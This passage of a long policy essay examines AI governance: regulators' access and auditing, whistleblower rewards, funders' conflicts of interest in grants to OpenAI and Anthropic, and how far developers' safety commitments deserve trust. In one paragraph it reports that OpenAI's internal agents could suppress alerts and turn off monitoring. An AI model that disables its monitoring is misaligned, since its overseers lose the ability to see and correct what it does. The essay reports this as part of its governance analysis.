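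Strine would also make a company's owners pay if the company could not, which addresses Shavell's problem that a business can cause more harm than it is worth. But making shareholders liable would radically change company law. And Strine writes mostly about harms such as unfair loan decisions and accidents with driverless cars, where courts can identify a victim and estimate the damage in money.

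### What regulators need to check

Regulators cannot enforce a promise if they can't find out whether the company kept it. California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena the next month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The dispute shows why regulators need a right to see test logs and incident reports before something goes wrong, without having to fight for each document.

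Regulators also need staff who can understand the information they receive. In late 2025 Bonta's office was planning to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic can pay far more for the same skills. Even good access may not be enough. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Inspectors would therefore have to test the monitoring system as well as read its records.

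Independent auditors could supply some of the missing expertise, but who pays them matters. In a 2013 study, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

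AI auditing is less precise than measuring smoke, and there may be too few qualified auditors to assign them at random. But a regulator could still collect fees from developers, choose the auditor and recheck some of the work.

Staff can reveal problems that inspectors and auditors don't think to look for. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. It also requires an internal reporting channel. But its main protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a risk may have to rely on more general laws.

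Protection from dismissal also doesn't make up for the money an employee could lose if a report lowers the company's share price. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. SB 53 has no similar reward, so an employee with a lot of company stock may still be better off keeping quiet.

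## What have funders of AI developers done, and how do their own stakes affect them?

Funders can attach conditions to money before they hand it over. In 2017, one funder used a grant to OpenAI to get a seat on its board. Since then, AI developers have become so rich that they and their staff may soon provide most of the money for studying AI's risks.

### A grant that came with a board seat

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to use as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

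Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives unusually detailed reasons for the grant. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in response. It expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI rather than from what the money paid for. It thought safety research would need support from the organisations building the most advanced AI, and saw only OpenAI and DeepMind as clearly in that group. It also thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on future policy problems.

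The grant page also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties bore on Open Philanthropy's judgment, because it had relied heavily on its technical advisers to decide which AI companies mattered most. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication.

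Hoffman (2017), an early critic of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI.

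The money probably mattered more than Hoffman assumed. The grant supplied nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that donors gave the nonprofit. It paid $10 million a year, about a fifth of the $51 million in expenses that the nonprofit listed for 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

### What the seat achieved

Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years to ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI's risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published such a review or made OpenAI another grant of this kind. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left the company to start Anthropic. While he was a director, OpenAI created its for-profit company and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. Outsiders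 do not know what he argued for in discussions of those decisions.

The fullest public defence of the grant comes from a participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The participant said Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but conceded that it is hard to show what difference one director makes. The participant thought OpenAI would probably have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner without the grant.

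Another participant was less sure that the grant did so little to speed OpenAI up, and compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. Another $30 million raises the chance of success from 63% to 73% for a laboratory that already has $100 million, but makes almost no difference for one that has $1 billion. The grant's defender replied that OpenAI would have needed only a modest success to raise another $30 million, and could have used that money to reach a bigger one.

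The defender also recalled that Altman had been happy to have Open Philanthropy join but did not need the deal. That makes the grant look less harmful, but it suggests that Karnofsky had little leverage over OpenAI.

The seat may have had a later effect through Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who joined the board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. It is unclear how much the grant contributed to her appointment. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, by which time he was married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

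### Investors with a mission

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a charity, also invested, as did Moskovitz, who had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind, partly to monitor it and press its founders about safety.

The early investors had some influence at first. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. Open Philanthropy was a leading AI safety funder, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic. Muehlhauser could raise concerns from inside the company, but Open Philanthropy would have found it awkward to fund a harsh critic of Anthropic.

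Tallinn has since expressed doubts. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The next month he told Semafor that it was good to have a safety-focused company, but that starting another one also spread dangerous technology. He said he wasn't sure anyone should be working on it.

Investors such as Tallinn can argue that their money replaces money from people who care less about safety. This argument is strongest when a company already has plenty of willing investors, as Anthropic does now. When Tallinn led its first round in 2021, Anthropic had no product and an unusual mission. If few others would have led that round, his money did more to create a new frontier developer than to keep out less careful investors.

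Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give away his fortune, led Anthropic's next round in April 2022. FTX supplied about $500 million of the $580 million. Amodei later said he had seen enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, and the largest buyer belonged to an Abu Dhabi state fund. Anthropic lost no control because the shares were non-voting, but ordinary investors now held a stake that was supposed to serve a mission.

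### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It ended the year as the largest American charity by assets, with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation's grants started small. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI smarter than people, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly two and a half cents for every $100 of its year-end assets. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the early grants "an embarrassingly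 small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. However, the OpenAI Foundation's wealth was almost entirely on paper, in a company whose shares did not trade publicly.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI, but set no deadline. The following March it promised to grant at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved that amount in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). At that rate of approval, committing $25 billion would take about 17 years.

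Under American law, private foundations that only make grants must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it. If it did, the foundation would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. The rule does apply to Musk's foundation, which lists AI safety among its causes and had $14.7 billion in assets. At the end of 2024 it was $400 million behind on its required payouts, according to an Economist investigation in Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk's foundation is opaque, miserly and self-serving*.

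The people who choose the OpenAI Foundation's grants matter as much as the total it gives. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, runs grants to help charities use AI. In May the Foundation also set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the programme on AI resilience, which includes model safety. He knows the technology far better than most grant-makers, but a researcher who wants to show that OpenAI's models are dangerous may have to ask one of the company's founders for money.

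### What Anthropic and its people have promised

In October 2026 Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. It also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, adding three for each share from longer-serving staff and one for each share from newer staff. About half the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares.

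The table gives an estimated value for each promise, based on share counts and press estimates in Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) and UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

| Promise | Value at the $83 offer price | Value at $120 in early December | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $102 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable for spending |
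| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | $29 billion | Some employees may not complete their gifts |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $46 billion | $66 billion | The total depends on how many pledges employees complete |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $161 billion | The founders can withdraw it |

The donors have irrevocably given away very little of this money. Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could sue a founder who kept the shares. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have not yet gone to an independent charity. Anthropic has promised to say more about how the fund will make decisions.

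An employee's gift becomes final once the shares reach a charity or a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants. But the fund can hold the money indefinitely. Most employees cannot sell or give away their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs.

OpenAI's staff have had fewer chances to give. In November 2025 the company let them donate shares for the first time since 2022, about 18 months later than they had expected, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). The shares had recently risen in value, partly because OpenAI's restructuring had reduced its nonprofit's claim on future profits, so staff could give more to the charities they chose.

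### How the money creates conflicts

A donor with a large stake in an AI company loses money if a safety campaign slows the company down. At the early December price, a 1% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost the Public Benefit Fund about $1 billion. The fund's managers might sincerely conclude that the $1 billion would do more good than the campaign, and they would have little incentive to look hard for mistakes in that argument.

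Moskovitz tried to reduce this kind of conflict. According to press reports, he and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth more than $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion. If the vehicle still holds the shares, they are probably worth several billion dollars. He can no longer profit from them personally, but he still has a conflict because any rise in their value would increase his charitable budget.

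Organisations that receive or hope for grants also face a conflict of interest. Employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching shares are worth about $95 billion at the early December price. If 5% of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $475 million a year, probably more than all philanthropists spent on it in 2024. UA.News reported that TechCrunch's interviews suggest AI safety groups will be among the main recipients. A group that hopes for such gifts may hesitate to call Anthropic reckless, even if no donor asks it to keep quiet.

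Jobs create a similar temptation. AI companies pay much more than nonprofits, and many safety researchers move between the two. A young researcher who publishes harsh criticism of a company may worry about applying there later.

Evaluators have the most direct conflict when the company they evaluate also pays them. The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, with money from OpenAI. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, although it had agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch later apologised for not being more open. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the secrecy made its score harder to trust.

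### What sponsorship does to research

The best evidence on funding bias comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined studies of how the results of drug and device research vary with who pays. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies favoured a drug, about two-thirds of sponsored ones would.

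Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A company can get a favourable result without faking anything, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

The difference was much larger in tobacco research. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke harms health. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it is not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The odds of reaching that conclusion were about 88 times higher for authors with industry ties, after allowing for differences such as the quality of the review.

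Money may not have changed these researchers' minds, because tobacco companies could hire people who already doubted the danger. Drug companies, too, may mostly pay to test products they expect to work. But choosing sympathetic researchers still distorts what the public reads, and a grant-maker can favor them without noticing. Funders who fear AI could make the opposite mistake by supporting researchers who share their fear, which would make AI's danger look more certain than it is.

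No comparable study of AI safety research seems to exist, so nobody knows how large the effect is there. Judging by the medical figures, it could range from modest to overwhelming, depending on how much the sponsor has at stake and how freely researchers can choose their methods.

### The case for taking the money

Funders who know a field well nearly always have ties to the people in it. In 2017 few people understood both advanced AI and its possible dangers, and many of them knew one another. If Open Philanthropy had excluded everyone with a friend at OpenAI, it would have lost some of its best advisers.

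Refusing money also has a downside. Suppose a research group can either accept $5 million from an AI company's staff or do $5 million less work. If the gift makes the work it funds 10% less useful, accepting is still better unless the gift also damages the group's other work. That could happen if the group is valued mainly for independent criticism, since people may discount everything it says about the company. A laboratory developing new technical methods has less to lose, because other researchers can check whether the methods work.

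Some donors defend holding AI shares as insurance. If AI advances quickly, both the danger and the value of the shares grow, so the donor has more money when safety research is most urgent. This argument is sensible for a donor who pays for research that does not threaten the companies' profits, but weaker for one who wants governments to slow AI down, because success would shrink the donor's budget.

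### Safeguards in use

Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, with the recipient, the amount and a short explanation. Few of its later grant pages describe personal ties as fully as the 2017 page did. Disclosure lets outsiders judge a decision, but it can make a conflict worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16, those paid for high guesses suggested about $20, and those who also had to disclose that they gained from high guesses suggested about $24. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

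The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other technologies, requires its managers to recuse themselves, or stay out of the decision, when they have close ties to an applicant. Recusal works well when one manager has a conflict of interest, but poorly when all of them do. If a fund's whole budget consists of Anthropic shares, recusal cannot remove the conflict from a decision about funding Anthropic's critics.

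Selling the shares removes the financial conflict, though the donor gives up any future gains. A blind trust, in which an independent manager trades without telling the owner, is a partial substitute. It takes time to work because the owner knows what went into the trust and remains conflicted until the manager sells those assets. No major funder of AI safety seems to have announced one.

Some organisations refuse money that would give them a conflict of interest. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. Anthropic says the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who oversee the company, hold no shares in it.

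Companies can also fund research through an independent body. Since 1980 American carmakers and the US government have shared the cost of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and has a board independent of both. In 2000 the institute confirmed research linking air pollution to early deaths, a result that carmakers had little reason to want. Leading AI developers tried a similar arrangement in 2023, when their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, set up a fund for safety research and had the nonprofit Meridian Institute administer it. The OpenAI nonprofit gave the fund $1 million in 2024. But Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum took over running the fund.

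## How should a funder weigh a stated commitment?

Even a funder who holds no AI shares has to decide how much weight to give an AI company's promises. A commitment can give outsiders evidence about the company and change the company's later incentives, but most public promises do little of either.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and hostages

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed party can convey through cheap talk. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants precautions to match the danger, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate them, so the regulator can't rely on them. But the developer can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.7, and the regulator would respond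 with precautions of 0.85 or 0.35. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is halfway between the two. Above 0.7 it prefers the stricter precautions and below 0.7 the looser ones, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted precautions 0.25 lower or more, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said.

Cheap talk is informative when the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing, but much less so when one of them stands to make billions from a launch. Funders also can't use it to distinguish between companies that all say the same thing. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which refer to humanity's benefit or a duty to humanity.

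Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an action can convey information that words cannot. In his model, employers cannot see which applicants are able. Able workers are worth 2 to them and others are worth 1, and a year of schooling costs able workers 0.5 and others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Able workers then gain by studying, because they keep 1.25 after the cost of schooling, while the others would keep only 0.5. Schooling therefore identifies able workers, even if it teaches them nothing, because it costs them less. Similarly, letting outsiders search a company's records and publish what they find would hurt the company much more if it has been breaking its own rules.

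A company can also change its own future incentives by putting up something it will lose if it breaks its word. Oliver Williamson compared this in 1983 to giving a hostage. The best hostage is valuable to the giver and nearly worthless to the holder, who might otherwise falsely claim a breach to keep it.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England's kings gained from a similar loss of freedom. Before the revolution of 1688, lenders had good reason to distrust the Crown. Afterwards the king depended for money on Parliament, which represented many of the lenders. Government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Later historians found that borrowing costs stayed high for decades, so lenders did not trust the new arrangement at once. A binding commitment also helps funders who worry about drift, because it still holds after sincere founders have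 changed their minds.

### How far a promise should move a funder

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere, meaning that it would put its mission first even at great expense. If *p* is that starting probability, and *s* and *i* are the shares of sincere and insincere companies that would take a given action, then the probability that the developer is sincere, after the funder sees it take that action, is *ps / (ps + (1 − p)i)*. The shares in the table are invented for illustration.

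| What the company does | Sincere companies that would | Insincere companies that would | Chance it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a promise | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Makes no promise | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Takes a binding step | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Could take the binding step but doesn't | 40% | 90% | 31% |

The promise is weak evidence because nearly every company would make it, sincere or not. Ten such promises would raise the chance of sincerity only to 63%, even if each were independent evidence, and promises from the same company are not. How much the binding step raises that chance depends heavily on how many insincere companies would take it. If 30% would, perhaps because it helped them recruit, the chance of sincerity would be 67%. A sceptic who began at 20% and accepted the table's figures would end at 60% after the binding step.

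Altman and Brockman published an essay on 30 November 2026 that contains promises of very different value. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported their statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. An insincere company could easily write that. They also promised to publish the "perplexity" of OpenAI's models over time, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though competitors might learn from it. OpenAI then released the data, which Mowshowitz welcomed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Outsiders could see OpenAI keep that promise, though this does not prove it will keep the one about superintelligence.

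### Six questions

Funders rarely have the numbers for a calculation like this, but they can usually answer six questions. Is the commitment specific? Can outsiders verify it? How much does it cost the company to keep? Who can change it? Who enforces it? Has the company kept it when doing so was expensive? The table applies these questions to four commitments.

| | Anthropic's former pause pledge | OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release | Embedded-evaluator pledge | Anthropic founders' giving pledge |
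|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Partly; Anthropic left the later danger levels largely undefined | Partly; OpenAI has not published the scope of "safety and security" | Fairly; "employee-level access" is a recognisable standard | Yes on the amount, 80% of their shares |
| Verifiable? | Partly; outsiders saw launches but not training | Barely; the known delays came out in court | Mostly, if evaluators can publish their terms | Partly; directors and executives must report gifts of shares |
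| Cost of keeping it? | Possibly months of sales and a lost lead | Up to billions of dollars for a long delay | Staff time, leaks, embarrassing findings | About $23 billion per founder at the early December price |
| Who can change it? | Anthropic | Not OpenAI alone; two attorneys general could take it to court | Each company | Each founder |
| Who enforces it? | Nobody outside Anthropic | The Foundation's safety committee, then the attorneys general | Nobody, though evaluators can complain or leave | Nobody |
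| Held when expensive? | No; Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | The company accepted two delays of unknown length | Largely at Anthropic; not yet at OpenAI | Untested |

A funder should first consider how much the company would give up by keeping its promise. If that is a lot, the funder should then find out whether the company can drop the promise without anyone's consent. This is better than adding up the answers to get a score, because a promise to publish a monthly blog post would do well on most of the questions despite being worth almost nothing.

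By that standard, the Foundation's power is the strongest of the four commitments, although Anthropic gets better grades than OpenAI on most safety scorecards. That power can bind OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of the company's sincerity. OpenAI accepted the terms when two states could have sued it, and an insincere company would probably have accepted them too.

Anthropic volunteered its pledge to pause AI development if safeguards fell behind, so the pledge was some evidence of good intentions, but its wording was loose. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy said that its safety levels "implicitly" required a pause.

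The evaluator pledge is the easiest to track in real time, because Anthropic and OpenAI made roughly the same promise and then carried it out differently. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object to redactions in public. These terms were negotiated. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

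OpenAI's terms, announced a month later, are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI chooses which employees the team may talk to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Transluce's team will have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will begin with a single large training run. A fourth organisation, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

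Mowshowitz, in thezvi, called the partners credible and the work valuable, but noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge of "employee-level access". They may hold a grudge, but anyone can compare the published terms with that pledge. Apollo did secure the important right to explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affected Apollo's conclusions.

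### Honest revision or retreat

Rules for a new technology sometimes need to change. A funder can better distinguish an honest revision from a retreat by checking whether the company gave notice, whether its reasons arose after it made the promise, and whether its revisions ever tighten the rule.

Advance notice of a change to a commitment gives staff, funders and regulators time to object, and an honest company loses little by giving it. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect. Its page of past versions links marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates but not for version 3.0, the biggest change. The two documents differ so much that a comparison might have been hard to read, but a short list of dropped promises would have been enough. OpenAI has less freedom to change its structure without notice, because it must tell the Delaware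 Department of Justice in advance about significant changes in corporate governance.

Two of the reasons for version 3.0, inconclusive tests and slow governments, were new. Anthropic (2026) also argued that one company alone might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. As an example, it cited the research institute RAND, which had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". But in the same announcement, Anthropic said it had recognised this difficulty when it wrote the original policy. A company that foresees a problem should include it in the promise as an exception, so the problem is a weak reason for dropping the promise later.

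Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the pledge, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he conceded that it had been easy to think otherwise. One participant in the online discussion replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. A funder can avoid this kind of dispute by reading the amendment clause before relying on a promise, and giving no weight to what staff say the promise means.

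A funder can learn from the direction of a company's revisions only by looking at several of them. If what the company learned were equally likely to loosen or tighten a rule, five revisions in a row would all loosen it about 3% of the time. A company whose first draft was too strict might loosen it more often than that in good faith. Tracking what the company must do separately from what it must disclose also helps. Version 3.0 loosened the rule on pausing and tightened the rules on reporting. A self-interested company would like that trade because reporting costs less than pausing, but the reports still help outsiders.

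Companies can also weaken a promise without deleting it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability. That promise remains in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can be fined under California's law for breaking the new framework, so a funder needs to know which of the two contains the promise.

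### Ways to make a promise bind

A condition on a grant works best if it names an act, a date and the evidence that would settle a dispute. Wang and colleagues recommend much the same for commitments to governments, and suggest that companies report on their progress six months after signing. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general set a deadline for appointing a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. That condition worked, since OpenAI met it with about six weeks to spare, although *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum. The agreement also has a weaker condition, that the company give the nonprofit the staff and resources it "reasonably" needs, and outsiders can't easily show whether the company has done so.

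Staged grants let a funder make payments depend on whether a developer keeps its commitments. Suppose a funder promises $30 million in three yearly payments, each made only after an evaluator publishes confirmation that the developer followed its safety framework. If the developer refuses the check, the remaining money could go to an independent watchdog. The funder would then gain nothing by inventing a breach, which is consistent with Williamson's advice about hostages, or assets pledged to back a promise.

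But staging works only if the recipient needs the money. At its October rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 65 minutes. Commercial investors have far more leverage than a funder making a payment of that size, and may use it against safety. Fried and Reiter cite Gad Weiss, who notes that venture capitalists can use staged financing to press a company to give safety a lower priority.

Board rights can last longer than a grant. A single seat, like the one Open Philanthropy obtained at OpenAI, provides information and one vote, but a director usually cannot publish what the board discusses. A veto is stronger. A funder might ask that nobody can alter the mission, abolish the safety committee or end outside audits without the funder's consent, and that these rights survive later funding rounds and a stock market listing. Only a young company is likely to agree. For an audit, the funder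 should choose and pay the auditor, and the grant agreement should guarantee access and publication.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract that AI developers would sign before anyone knows whether they will become enormously rich. It would bind them to give away a share of any extraordinary profits. In the proposal's example, payments rise in brackets, like income tax. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year.

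| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that made $2 trillion in a year would give away about $171 billion ($10.8 billion from the second bracket and $160 billion from the third). Anthropic's operating profit in its best reported quarter was under $1 billion, far below the level at which the first payment would be due.

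Signing a windfall clause would cost a company little today, because most companies will never make enough profit to trigger it. Signing is therefore a weak signal of sincerity, but it is easier to obtain than a promise that requires an immediate sacrifice. The company could still avoid paying by spending its profits on growth, or by paying high prices to a cloud supplier that owns part of it. It could also persuade the other party to release it from the contract, so the contract needs a beneficiary that would lose money by agreeing. OpenAI's profit caps had a similar purpose, and its nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps in 2025. No frontier developer seems to have signed a windfall clause.

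### What outsiders can now check

In 2020 Miles Brundage and many co-authors listed ten ways for AI developers to make claims that others could verify. Some were institutional, such as third-party audits, rewards for finding flaws and shared records of incidents. Others relied on software, such as audit trails, or on hardware that could measure computing use precisely.

Audits were still rudimentary three years later. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release. But according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the centre cautioned that a reliable judgement would require tests on the final model and the chance to train it further. Its work with developers consisted of informal pilots.

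By late 2026 evaluators could examine models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI lists model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things it may share. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access matters because testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack.

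Even with access, outsiders may not understand what they find. The three outside researchers who investigated that attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. The hardware methods on Brundage's list have also made less visible progress. A promise to pause training would be much easier to believe if outsiders could confirm from the chips that training had stopped, but no frontier developer is known to offer this.

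### Two objections

One objection to strict scoring is that it penalizes the companies that promise most. A developer that never promised to pause can't break that promise, so Anthropic may look worse than a rival that took fewer precautions all along. That would discourage companies from making commitments.

Funders can avoid this by judging conduct and reliability separately. They should compare what companies do, whatever they promised, to decide which is safest, and look at what happened to a company's previous promises to decide how much to rely on its next one. Anthropic could have the best conduct in the industry and still give funders reason to trust its promises less. If companies could break promises without consequence, funders would learn nothing from them. Version 3.0 should make broken promises rarer, because it separates what Anthropic intends to do alone from what it recommends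 for the whole industry.

Distrust may also discourage careful developers. If funders and safety researchers treat every company as insincere, a careful one gets no reward for its restraint and may lose good staff to a careless one. It may also stop offering voluntary access if they respond to every offer with scorn.

This is a good argument against blanket cynicism, which would ignore the difference between 86% and 31% in the example above. It is a weaker argument against asking for binding terms, since a sincere company gives up less by accepting them than an insincere one does. A sincere company may still refuse, because binding terms can prevent it from correcting a bad rule or responding to an emergency. Funders can make refusal less likely by allowing changes with notice and an independent reviewer's consent, and by saying in advance what would earn their trust.

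### Funding a developer or funding its critics

A given sum of money now makes a much bigger difference to outside scrutiny than to a leading developer. In August 2026 METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. Anthropic raised about 1,500 times as much in November. Another $10 million would increase METR's total by 14% but make no noticeable difference to Anthropic.

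METR can examine only what a developer lets it see, and it has raised so much that it may now need skilled people more than money. Smaller organisations that read companies' policies, go to court or support whistleblowers don't need a developer's permission, and may make better use of the next grant. Funders should also support several evaluators, so that a developer cannot escape criticism by ending its arrangement with one.

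Funding a developer makes more sense when it is young, has few other backers and will accept strong conditions. Even then, the grant may help create another competitor, which could do more harm than the conditions prevent. With an established developer, a small investment can still buy a little leverage, such as a shareholder's right to sue Anthropic's directors over the company's public-benefit obligations.
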